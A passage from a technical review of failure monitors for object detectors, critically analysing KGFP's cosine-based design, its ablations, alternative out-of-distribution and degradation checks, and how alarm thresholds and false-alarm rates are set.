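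KGFP compares vectors from two different encoders, and Liang and colleagues also found that networks with different random starting weights have different cones. So before training, an unrelated pair of vectors may well be nearly perpendicular or at some other fixed angle. Training on tens of thousands of images pulls the two cones together, because a safe image has a low loss only if its two vectors nearly coincide.

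Suppose the outputs of each encoder have an average cosine of 0.5 among themselves. Each vector then has a part common to all images, with a length of √0.5 = 0.71, and a part that varies from image to image. If the common parts of the two encoders point the same way, an unrelated pair has an average cosine of 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. A pair with this cosine would still trigger an alarm at a threshold of, say, 0.843. If the average cosine within each encoder were 0.85 instead, unrelated pairs usually wouldn't trigger it.

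Zimmermann and colleagues checked for the extreme case, in which all embeddings collapse to one vector. They report that the mean cosine stayed below 0.9 during training, although in early trials the embeddings did collapse when the encoder on DINO's side had seven or more layers. A mean below 0.9 rules out complete collapse but still allows quite narrow cones. The cones may also be narrower in practice than on COCO, because images from a single setting tend to be more alike. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, expect medical images to occupy a smaller cone than everyday photographs for this reason, and the same reasoning would apply to frames from a single stretch of road or factory hall.

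In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed more and more from the training data. As the difference grew, the outputs mostly drifted towards a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. In the smaller networks that they examined layer by layer, the features of unfamiliar inputs shrank in the later layers, so the fixed terms that the network adds at each layer dominated the result. They found exceptions, including images altered to fool a network, and can't yet say exactly when the pattern holds.

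If a share q of the training images is unsafe, the constant prediction that minimises KGFP's average cross-entropy loss is p = q, which corresponds to s = 1 − 2q. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe images, s is 0 and the vectors are perpendicular, as Zimmermann and colleagues expect, though for a different reason. With 13.5% unsafe images, as in TRIM's lidar data, s is 0.73 and the angle is 43 degrees. With 5%, s is 0.9, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.843 would accept every image for which it fell back on this constant.

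So an unfamiliar image might trigger an alarm by default, but that probably depends more on the mix of training images than on the geometry of 64 dimensions. This is partly extrapolation, since Kang and colleagues didn't test networks that output a cosine. They propose choosing the loss so that the default is the cautious action. In one experiment, an image classifier earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and could abstain for 0. When the network learned to predict these points, its default prediction was −3.5 points for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained. A monitor's designers could get a similar effect by giving both labels equal weight in training, which would move the default to a right angle. A wrong default would be hard to notice, since, as *Exactness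 at Inference* (2026) points out, a plausible mid-range constant arouses less suspicion than a wildly wrong output.

### What each component contributes

In their ablations, Zimmermann and colleagues measure person recall among the images that KGFP accepts, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. They test on COCO's validation images and on COCO-O, which contains six kinds of unfamiliar images: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs in bad weather. Without a monitor, YOLOv8l finds 64.3% of the people in the COCO images and an average of 29.1% in COCO-O.

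| Version | COCO | COCO-O average |
|---|---|---|
| Full KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |
| No attention across scales | 83.4% | 31.0% |
| No self-attention after fusion | 84.2% | 34.1% |
| No cross-attention to DINO | 83.4% | 32.5% |
| No attention at all | 82.3% | 31.1% |
| Classifier head instead of cosine | 83.7% | 34.2% |

On COCO, the attention steps contribute little. KGFP gains 20.2 percentage points over the detector alone, and still gains 18.0 without any attention. On COCO-O, the gain is much smaller but depends more on attention, falling from 5.1 points to 2.0 when all attention is removed. Most of that loss seems to come from removing the attention across scales, since removing this step alone reduces the gain just as much. Self-attention after fusion makes practically no difference, so a designer who wanted a simpler monitor could start by leaving it out.

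Without cross-attention, the DINO embedding enters KGFP only through its own encoder and no longer affects the detector's side. This version best matches the description of KGFP as a comparison of two separate sources. It loses only 1.1 points on COCO and 1.7 on COCO-O, and cross-attention to a single vector can do little anyway.

In the last row, which is the most informative about the angular score, a small network trained to output the score directly replaces the cosine. On COCO the cosine is better by 0.8 points. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the cosine gives the monitor a more suitable structure for predicting failures, and they note that it needs fewer trainable weights. It does need fewer weights, but a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence that its structure is more suitable. On COCO-O the two versions are equal. If wide angles gave a default alarm on unfamiliar images,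 the cosine should have done better there, because the small network has no such geometric property. This is the only comparison that tests the argument about near-perpendicular vectors, and it does not support that argument, though averages over six very different kinds of image could hide an effect in one of them.

In the unfamiliar COCO-O images that KGFP accepted, the detector still missed about two thirds of the people on average. KGFP therefore accepts many images that it should have flagged.

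Sampling error makes some of these gaps hard to interpret. Even if all of the roughly 11,000 people annotated in COCO's validation set were in accepted images, a recall of 84.5% would have a standard error of about 0.35 points. The actual error is larger because the accepted images contain fewer people, and people in the same photograph tend to be found or missed together. Part of this error cancels when two versions are compared on the same images. But the tables give only one figure per version, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of less than a point may be due to the random starting weights.

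Zimmermann and colleagues also tried final vectors of 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, and varied the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The 64-number vectors gave the best results with an optimiser called LARS, and switching to the more common Adam made little difference at that length. Vectors of 512 numbers failed almost completely, as did vectors of 256 numbers with Adam. Recall on COCO in these two settings was between 65% and 67%, barely above the 64.3% of the detector without a monitor, so their scores contained almost no information about misses.

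Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to overparameterisation, meaning too many weights for the amount of data. They add that random vectors come closer to perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows, which makes the cosine less discriminating. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the default-alarm argument, in which the same property is an advantage. It also isn't very convincing in itself, because the standard deviation of a random cosine falls from 0.125 in 64 dimensions to 0.044 in 512, which would make a trained match easier to distinguish from chance. A slow loss of discrimination should also produce a gradual decline, but the other four settings in the table all stay between 83.1% and 84.5%. A drop of more than 15 points looks more like failed training. Adam failed at 256 dimensions but not at 64, which suggests that tuning was part of the problem, so there is little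 reason to think that 64 is special.

### Which foundation model

In the last ablation, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the foundation model, DINO, with CLIP, SigLIP, or DINO's successor, DINOv2. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from images paired with text, but it uses a different loss.

| Foundation model | Weights | Learns from text | COCO | COCO-O average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 86 million | no | 85.1% | 34.2% |
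| SigLIP | 87 million | yes | 84.8% | 35.2% |
| DINOv2 | 304 million | no | 84.4% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | 427 million | yes | 84.5% | 32.6% |

All four models are within 0.7 points of each other on COCO. SigLIP learns from text, yet it trails DINO by only 0.3 points on COCO and beats it by a point on COCO-O. DINOv2 learns without text and does worse than SigLIP on both. These results hardly support Zimmermann and colleagues' view that DINO leads because it learns without text. If anything, the models differ by size, with the two small ones doing slightly better than the two large ones on both sets of images, but these differences are also small enough to be chance.

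Perhaps more surprisingly, DINOv2 brought no improvement. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (*DINOv2*, 2023) trained it on 142 million selected images, about a hundred times as many as the ImageNet photographs used for DINO. They also added a second training task, in which the student reconstructs the teacher's output for hidden patches of the image, so that the network learns more about individual regions. KGFP's use of one vector per image may explain the lack of improvement, since much of what DINOv2 adds is in the patch vectors, which KGFP discards and ReAP uses. Testing a version of KGFP with cross-attention to those patch vectors would be more interesting than swapping in another model.

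The choice among these four models affects the score so little that someone building such a monitor can base it on speed, licence or memory instead. The table provides less evidence about whether a foundation model is needed at all, since every row uses one.

The COCO figures are also inconsistent. KGFP scores 85.1% in the DINO row but 84.5% in the main result and in the full KGFP row of the first ablation, although all three are supposed to describe KGFP with DINO. The COCO-O average is 34.2% in all three. If the two COCO figures come from separate training runs of the same system, chance alone can shift the result by 0.6 points, nearly the whole range across the four foundation models.

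Alternatively, the runs may have used different versions of DINO. The stated input size of 518 by 518 pixels is that of DINOv2, which Oquab and colleagues trained at that size for a short period at the end because small objects disappear at low resolution. DINOv2 usually divides images into squares 14 pixels wide, and 518 is 37 × 14. The DINO model named in the table uses squares 16 pixels wide, which don't fit evenly into 518. A mid-sized DINOv2 model also produces embeddings of 768 numbers, so the embedding length doesn't show which model produced the main result.

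The paper appeared in June 2026 in CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, the proceedings of a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Zimmermann and colleagues have published their code, trained models and extracted features, so other researchers can check which DINO they used. Researchers could also retrain the 2.6 million weights several times from different random starts to see which gaps in these tables are larger than the noise. This should take little compute because the features are already extracted.

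## Simpler checks that use only one of the two models

KGFP runs two large networks on every frame and learns from tens of thousands of labelled images. This is worthwhile only if it catches more of the detector's misses than a check built on one network. Such a check could use a foundation model to measure how closely a frame resembles the detector's training images. It could instead use the detector's own features, which may look different when the detector misses a person. Researchers have built several monitors of both kinds, but many tested for unfamiliar or degraded images rather than for missed people.

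### Familiarity of the whole image

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) use only the foundation model in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They compute an embedding for every image in the driving system's training set, model how these embeddings are distributed, and score a new frame by how well its embedding fits that distribution. The method needs no failure labels, and it works even when the perception software is proprietary and engineers can't read its features.

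Their cheapest score is mean-feature similarity. If f₁ to fₙ are the training embeddings and f̄ is their mean, the score of a new embedding f is

c(f) = cos(f, f̄)

A second version averages the cosine between f and each training embedding. Keser and colleagues treat it as slower because it makes n comparisons per frame, but the averaging can be done in advance. If f and each training embedding are first scaled to length 1, the average cosine equals the dot product of f with the average training embedding. Both versions therefore reduce the training set to a single vector.

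The mean embedding is a poor summary of the training images if they fall into groups. Suppose half the embeddings are (1, 0), for daytime streets, and half are (0, 1), for tunnels. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). A new image at (0.7, 0.7) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the mean, the best possible score, although no training image looks like it. The training images themselves score only 0.71.

A Gaussian mixture handles this case by fitting several bell-shaped clouds to the embeddings:

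log p(f) = log Σₖ πₖ N(f | μₖ, Σₖ)

Cloud k has centre μₖ, a spread given by the covariance matrix Σₖ, and a share πₖ of the data. With one narrow cloud around each group, the image halfway between them gets a low density.

The most flexible model in the benchmark is a normalizing flow, an invertible network g that learns to turn the training embeddings into a standard normal distribution. The density of a new embedding is then

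log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J(f)|

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives and corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. Suppose an embedding were a single number, and the training values had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The map g(f) = (f − 5) / 2 would make them standard normal, with a derivative of 0.5 everywhere. The density at 5 is 0.399 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the density at 11 is 0.0044 × 0.5 = 0.002, so a value of 11 counts as about 90 times less likely. For long embeddings, each layer of the flow keeps half of the numbers and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, which keeps both the inverse and the determinant easy to calculate.

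Keser and colleagues fitted these models to Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes, and set the threshold so that 95% of unseen Cityscapes images passed. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that also passed when the model was a flow (lower is better).

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | DINO (ViT-B/16) | DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
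| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 34% | 76% | 54% |
| Objects inserted by a generative model | 2% | 49% | 80% | 63% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 48% | 74% | 88% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 10% | 34% | 70% |
| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 12% | 3% | 37% |
| Real rain | 35% | 25% | 68% | 67% |

Grounding DINO does best in most rows. It is an object detector that takes text prompts, so its features have to record individual objects. It also needs the flow, because 82% of the images with inserted objects passed with mean-feature similarity, compared with 2% with the flow. The choice of density model mattered much less for CLIP.

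DINO, the model in KGFP, performs rather poorly. DINOv2's embeddings hardly change in fog, which helps with recognising objects but makes the fog hard to detect. In KGFP, however, swapping the foundation model made little difference. Perhaps a network trained on labelled misses can use information in the embedding that a density model does not use.

Grounding DINO with a flow clearly outperforms both ordinary networks and older out-of-distribution (OOD) methods. Keser and colleagues conclude the same about foundation models in general, but this is less true. They also compared two copies of ResNet-50, each with a Gaussian mixture. The copy from CLIP separated real obstacles from normal scenes with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.76 for a copy trained only on ImageNet. In dense fog, the CLIP copy scored 0.85 and the ImageNet copy 0.92, and the ImageNet copy also did better with raindrops. GradNorm,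 an older method that uses gradients from inside the monitored network, reached 0.98 in the fog but only 0.45 on the inserted objects. Broad training seems to help with new objects more than with weather. The figures probably also overstate the foundation models' performance a little, because the paper's main tables show only the two best variants of each.

Keser and colleagues tested whether familiarity is related to errors. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes and ran it on the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the Indian images by their density under Grounding DINO's flow and kept only the most familiar ones. They measured accuracy as mean IoU (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and annotated pixels averaged over the classes.

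| Images kept | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 |

Two other segmentation networks improved by 4.1 and 4.7 points. So the familiar images were easier, but the filter had to reject three quarters of the data to achieve these gains. mIoU is only roughly an average over images, but if it were exactly that, the rejected images would have scored about 41.7. The network did nearly as well on most of the rejected images as on the full set.

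The ranking also doesn't show that a monitor set at the usual threshold would have rejected practically all of the Indian images, including those on which the network did best.

The pedestrian between the vans presents the opposite difficulty. Parked vans and pedestrians are very common in street scenes, so the density is high whether or not the detector finds the person.

### Comparing regions with a store of safe scenes

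A whole-image embedding may also overlook a small but important oddity. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, therefore compare images region by region. They run DINOv2 on images from drives that the vehicle handled safely and store its 256 patch vectors for each image. At runtime, every patch of the new frame gets a score from its best match in the store:

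s(p) = − max over stored patches e of cos(p, e)

A patch with no close match gets a high score and triggers an alarm at that place in the image. (The formula in the paper also takes the maximum over the patches of the new frame. Read literally, one familiar patch of road would make the whole frame look normal, but the paper's heat maps show separate scores for each region.)

The threshold is a quantile of the safe images' own scores. When scoring each safe image, Ronecker and colleagues exclude all frames from the same drive from the comparison. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so comparing an image with its neighbours would always produce an excellent match and make the threshold far too strict.

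In a second version, one model proposes objects, another outlines them, and the monitor averages the DINOv2 vectors within each outline. Both versions can discard very small flagged areas, which are mostly noise.

The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with scenes modelled on real incidents in which Teslas reacted to a stop sign on a billboard and to traffic lights on the back of a truck. Other scenes contained objects absent from the store, such as a robot. An alarm counted as correct if the flagged region overlapped the anomaly with an IoU of at least 0.3. With small areas removed, the object version caught 54% of the traffic-light scenes, 37% of the unknown objects and 17% of the billboard stop signs, and raised false alarms in 17% of normal frames. The patch version caught 57% of the unknown objects but only 4% of the stop signs, and raised false alarms in 36% of normal frames.

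GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 33% of all anomalies with 3% false alarms, while the object version of the method caught 44%. Ronecker and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Newer general-purpose models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so this result is weak evidence of how the method compares with prompting a current one.

Unusual bushes and buildings caused false alarms. In one scene, the patch version flagged a truck whose model was missing from the store, but not the traffic lights on the truck. Ronecker and colleagues infer from these errors that the patch version responds mainly to visual novelty. A stop sign on a billboard is hard for it to flag, because the sign is a familiar object and only the billboard around it makes it odd. A pedestrian that the detector missed is harder still, because nothing in the picture is odd and the pedestrian will match the many others in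 the store.

### Unusual detector features

Unlike foundation-model embeddings, the detector's own features depend on the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted three OOD methods to YOLOv8l's feature maps to compare them with KGFP. They fitted each method to safe images only and treated unsafe images as anomalies. All three methods were designed for image classification, where a network gives one answer per image, so they are less suited to a detector.

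**Nearest neighbours.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, store the training vectors, and score a new image by its distance to the k-th closest one. Using the k-th instead of the closest means that one freak training image can't make a similar freak look normal. The distance is closely related to the cosine, since for two vectors of length 1

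‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Between vectors of length one, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, and a right angle corresponds to 1.41. Sun and colleagues used the 50th nearest neighbour for CIFAR-10. When 95% of familiar images passed, 29% of unfamiliar ones also passed, compared with 38% for an older method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution for each class. The detector version averages each of the three feature maps over the image and uses the fifth nearest neighbour for each map separately.

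**GRAM.** *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) describes a check based on which channels are active together. The Gram matrix entry for channels i and j of a feature map is the sum, over all cells, of the product of their values. If channel i has the values 1, 0 and 2 in three cells and channel j has 0, 3 and 1, the entry is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The method records the lowest and highest value of each entry over the training images and adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside these ranges. It repeats this with the features raised to higher powers, which gives strong activations more weight.

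Sastry and Oore check the network's activity against the class it predicted, so an image with dog-like activity and the label "car" stands out. A street scene has no single predicted class, so the detector version has one range per entry for all safe images. These ranges become very wide over thousands of varied photographs.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that features vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The method finds these directions in the training data and measures the residual, which is the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them. Suppose the training features all lie near the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The vector (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) on the line and a residual of (1, −1), with a length of 1.41. The vector (50, 50) is on the line, so its residual is 0 even if it is far from the training data.

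Wang and colleagues found that the residual alone worked poorly where the unfamiliar images differed from known classes only in fine detail. Their full score therefore combines it with the network's class scores l₁ to l_C and is equivalent to

α ‖residual‖ − ln Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

where α brings the two parts to the same scale. An image looks suspicious if its residual is long and no class fits well. The detector version keeps 100 directions per feature map and uses the residual alone, so it drops the part that Wang and colleagues added to fix this weakness.

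In Zimmermann and colleagues' tests on COCO, all three were close to chance at separating safe images from unsafe ones, far behind KGFP. Dilution may be one reason. The distant pedestrian from the earlier example covers about 15 of the 6,400 cells in YOLOv8l's finest map. Even if the pedestrian doubled a channel's value in those cells, the average over the map would rise by only about 0.2%. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because some monitors that learn from labelled failures also average the features over the image and still predict misses fairly well.

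### Learning from the detector's own misses

The LFA monitor works on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, which use the same four-stage backbone. LFA averages the feature map of each stage over the image, converts the four results to vectors of equal length, and combines them in an attention step. A small classifier then predicts whether the detector missed anything. *LFA* compares this monitor with two simpler ones trained on the same labels. One uses only the detector's confidence scores, and the other uses only the features of the last stage. The table gives the AUROC, which is comparable within a row but not between rows.

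| Dataset and detector | Confidence scores | Last stage | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA is best in every row, but on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving dataset, its lead over the confidence scores is small. This is surprising because raw confidence did badly as an alarm signal in other work. A classifier trained on the scores, however, can learn patterns in them, for example that a frame with many detections, several of them uncertain, probably contains a miss. The crowding effect may partly explain the small gap here too. Every more elaborate design should be compared against a trained monitor on the output scores as a simple baseline.

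LFA's clearest gain over the last-stage monitor is with Faster R-CNN on KITTI. Both failed to flag 19.9% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, but about 62% of LFA's alarms were correct, against 54% for the last-stage monitor. These two precision figures were calculated from the published F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct).

A version that averages the four stages instead of using learned attention reaches an AUROC of 0.820, a little over halfway from the last-stage monitor to LFA. The paper calls learned attention essential for minimising missed errors, because the averaging version missed 27.8% of them. But the two versions have practically identical F1 scores, so LFA must have raised more false alarms while catching more errors. Lowering the averaging version's threshold might have had much the same effect.

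With DETR on KITTI, LFA had the best AUROC but failed to flag 21% of the frames with a miss, compared with 6% for the last-stage monitor. The paper attributes this to DETR making few errors, which left the labels unbalanced, but that seems inconsistent with its own results. If the F1 scores refer to frames with a miss, the last-stage monitor's results require such frames to make up at least about 60% of the test set. A difference in the two monitors' effective thresholds is a more likely explanation.

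The attention weights suggest which stages contain the signal. The second stage got half of the weight on KITTI, and the third stage got two thirds on BDD100K. The first stage got almost none on either dataset.

*TRIM* tests whether a monitor does better with several frames. Its detector, CenterPoint, works on lidar point clouds from nuScenes, a dataset of 20-second drives. For each channel of the detector's early feature maps, TRIM computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and two percentiles. The best version uses 1,920 of these statistics per frame, taken from two early blocks. A small network processes the current frame and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability of a miss in the current frame.

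TRIM has an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for an otherwise identical monitor that uses a single frame. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, TRIM has a false-alarm rate of 75.9%, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame monitor. The test set has 6,019 frames, of which 918 contain a miss. At this threshold, TRIM flags 79% of all frames. It catches about 872 of the frames with a miss and raises about 3,870 false alarms, about 300 fewer than the single-frame monitor. With the threshold set to catch half of the misses, TRIM's false-alarm rate is 23.9%.

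Even this gain depends on the configuration. When TRIM also used a later feature map, going from one frame to four raised the AUROC but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall unchanged. The later map on its own was the weakest source. This comparison of seven combinations used the test scenes, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new data.

TRIM can also warn of future misses, with an AUROC of 0.697 for misses half a second ahead and 0.668 for misses 2.5 seconds ahead. The paper acknowledges that persistent errors may contribute to these results. A detector that misses a half-hidden cyclist now will often still miss the cyclist half a second later, so the results are probably less impressive than they sound.

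TRIM's nearest-neighbour baseline provides the most useful result for judging the OOD methods. It uses features from all three maps to measure a frame's distance to 50 frames without a miss, and it had an AUROC of 0.617. A single-frame monitor trained on the same features reached 0.679. Unusual features were therefore somewhat predictive of misses here, but training on labels increased the margin over chance by about half, from 0.117 to 0.179.

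### Distance from a clean image

Blur, noise, compression and bad weather are common causes of detector failure, and a monitor can check for them without failure labels. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) attach a small network to the detector's backbone and train it to recognise how an image has deteriorated, regardless of the image's content. They apply the same sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression, to two unrelated photographs, say a kitchen and a beach. Training moves the network's output vectors for these two images closer together and away from the vectors of images with other degradations.

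It also pushes them away from copies that Becker and colleagues made by cutting out the central half of the degraded image and enlarging it. Each copy shows much the same content with less detail, so the network has to learn small differences in quality. Results on severe degradations got clearly worse without these copies.

The average vector of clean training images, μ, serves as the reference point or prototype. For a new image with vector z, both scaled to length 1, the score is

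S = 1 − z · μ

which is 0 for an image that points exactly along the prototype and grows as the angle widens. KGFP also relies on a cosine, but there both vectors come from the current frame. Here the second vector is fixed.

The tests used copies of COCO photographs degraded at five levels of severity. With features from the detector YOLOv10-m, the AUROC for telling clean images from degraded ones was 0.886 at the mildest level and 0.971 at the most severe. A threshold that accepted 95% of clean images also accepted 26% of the mildly degraded images and 9% of the severely degraded ones. The small network added 0.67 milliseconds per image.

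Becker and colleagues ran GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM on the same detector's features and got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.66 at the mildest level of degradation and 0.75 to 0.86 at the most severe. These methods therefore respond to changes in the image itself, which helps explain why they fail to find missed people in ordinary COCO photographs. BRISQUE, a 2012 quality measure that uses only pixel statistics, scored 0.747 and 0.825 at the same two levels, beating all three on mild degradation. A plain classifier trained on the new method's features and degradations to tell clean images from degraded ones scored 0.854 and 0.902. The new method's special training objective therefore improves the result, but much of the result comes from having degraded examples to learn from.

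Averages over many kinds of damage obscure weak results on some of them. The monitor recognised noise almost perfectly even at the mildest level, but its score for darkening stayed at chance for the first four levels of one test series and rose to 0.98 only at the fifth. It could therefore fail to detect a gradual loss of light at dusk for quite a while.

Without further training, the method also separated clean from degraded images in five other datasets, including street scenes and drone views. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.95 at the mildest level of degradation and 0.97 or higher at the most severe. Each test compared a dataset's clean images with degraded copies of the same images, so the results show that the ranking carries over to other datasets, but not that one threshold would suit every camera. Becker and colleagues say that a new camera may need recalibration.

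The tests on real weather were harder. They compared clear-weather frames with bad-weather frames from three driving datasets, first with the original training data and then with artificial snow, fog and rain added to that data.

| Dataset | Weather | Original training | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | heavy snow | 0.689 | 0.719 |
| Seeing Through Fog | dense fog | 0.774 | 0.815 |
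| Seeing Through Fog | heavy rain | 0.788 | 0.867 |
| BDD100K | heavy rain | 0.650 | 0.885 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy snow | 0.853 | 0.953 |
| DSERT-RoLL | heavy rain | 0.642 | 0.813 |
| DSERT-RoLL | dense fog | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light snow | 0.513 | 0.810 |
| DSERT-RoLL | light rain | 0.603 | 0.776 |

Simulated weather helped in every case, and in some cases a lot, so it is worth using when developers know which conditions to expect. Heavy snow in the Seeing Through Fog dataset remained difficult even with the simulation. Becker and colleagues manually removed ambiguous images, such as those showing a wet road but no visible rain, from the rain sets of the first two datasets. Results would probably be worse on unfiltered driving footage.

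Becker and colleagues state that their score measures image quality and does not predict the detector's errors. Across 120 combinations of degradation and severity, the ones that the monitor separated most easily were mostly those that hurt the detector most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But this correlation compares combinations, so it doesn't show that the score predicts missed objects in individual images. The monitor may raise an alarm on a blurred frame in which the detector finds the one large pedestrian in the middle, and it will pass a sharp frame even if the detector misses a pedestrian between two vans.

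### What a combined check has to beat

Zimmermann and colleagues also used failure labels to train small networks that predict YOLOv8l's misses from the DINO embedding alone. On COCO, these networks did better than the three OOD methods but much worse than KGFP. An embedding can reflect that a scene is dark or crowded, but it does not depend on which people the detector found.

The strongest single-model competitor is probably a monitor like LFA, which is trained on the detector's features and its misses. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test one. The baselines they ran on YOLOv8l's features used only safe images, and every version of KGFP in their ablations still received an embedding from a foundation model. KGFP therefore had two advantages over GRAM, nearest neighbours and ViM, the failure labels and the second model, and it is unclear how much of its large lead comes from DINO. A network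 trained on the same labels with YOLOv8l's features alone would separate the two effects, and it would need only one large network at runtime.

The table sets out what each check requires and where it is weakest.

| Check | Labels | Access to the detector | Second model | Failures it is likely to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of whole-image embeddings | none | none | yes | misses in ordinary scenes |
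| Store of local embeddings | a record of safely handled drives | none | yes | missed objects that resemble stored ones |
| GRAM, nearest neighbours, ViM | a set of safe images | features | no | misses that barely change the features |
| LFA | images labelled for misses | features of all backbone stages | no | objects that leave no trace in the features |
| TRIM | lidar sequences labelled for misses | early features | no | the same, and objects outside its corridor |
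| Distance from clean images | none, only clean images | features | no | misses in clear images, gradual darkening |

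## Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score needs a cut-off to trigger an alarm. KGFP flags an image if the cosine similarity between the detector's vector and DINO's vector falls below the cut-off. A higher cut-off catches more missed people but also interrupts the system with more false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the cut-off used in operation.

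### From score to decision

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect annotated images that played no part in training the detector or the monitor, and keep the safe ones.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each and sort the scores.
3. Choose the share of safe images that the system can afford to flag.
4. Read off the score at that position in the list and freeze it.

With 1,000 safe images and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is just above the 50th lowest cosine similarity. The procedure uses no unsafe images, so it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

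Zimmermann and colleagues used roughly 6,400 COCO images held out from KGFP's training to set a cosine threshold of 0.843 for a rate of 5%. Anyone who retrains KGFP would have to set the threshold again, because the same score can mean different things in different models. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public detectors on the same photographs and raised an alarm if any box had a confidence of at least 0.5. One detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. To miss 5%, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second 0.42.

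The "5% FPR" in the KGFP paper needs some care, because a "positive" could be an image that the monitor flags or one that it accepts as safe. If it were an accepted image, an FPR of 0% would describe a very strict gate that lets no unsafe image through. But the paper equates 0% with having no gate. It reports that the share of people missed is 56.6% lower at 5% FPR than at 0%, and this figure comes out only if person recall at 0% is the detector's own 64.3%: (84.5 − 64.3) / (100 − 64.3) = 0.566. So the FPR must be the share of safe images flagged. (Strictly, a gate at 0% could still reject unsafe images that score worse than every safe one.)

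Designers can also start from costs. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), the user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Taylor and colleagues use it to decide which boxes a detector keeps, but the reasoning also works for a monitor. If an image is unsafe with probability p, an alarm costs 1 − p false alarms on average and silence costs λp. The alarm is the cheaper option when

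p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

KGFP's cut-off of 0.843 corresponds to a nominal p of 0.079, which gives a λ of about 12. If that probability were accurate, the 5% rule would mean accepting 12 false alarms per avoided miss. The probability may well be inaccurate, since Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how often images with a given p are unsafe. A designer may still find a ratio of 12 to 1 easier to discuss than a cosine.

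### How many alarms to expect

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If all of them are safe, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 flagged frames an hour, or one every two seconds.

They wouldn't arrive so evenly, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and tend to get similar scores. If a typical false alarm lasted 20 frames, the 1,800 frames would make up 90 separate alarms, or one every 40 seconds. That is still far too many for a system that brakes at each alarm, though it may be acceptable for one that only saves the images for later inspection. Reducing this to one 20-frame alarm an hour would require a rate of 20 / 36,000, or about 0.06% of safe frames. These rates are averages, and the number of alarms can vary from place to place. One car might drive all day without an alarm while another gets one for the whole length of a badly lit street.

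The share of alarms that are real depends on how common misses are. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of unsafe frames and 5% of safe ones:

| Unsafe frames | Real alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,800 | 900 | 92% |
| 15.25% | 3,294 | 1,526 | 68% |
| 1% | 216 | 1,782 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 1,798 | 1% |

The monitor performs equally well in every row. The second row uses the share of test frames with a miss in *TRIM*. A better detector on an easy road would be closer to the last two rows, where nearly every alarm is false. Improving the detector therefore makes a larger share of alarms false, even if the monitor doesn't get worse. A test set full of unsafe images, as COCO may be with this detector, makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be for a driver or operator.

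### Which images to tune on

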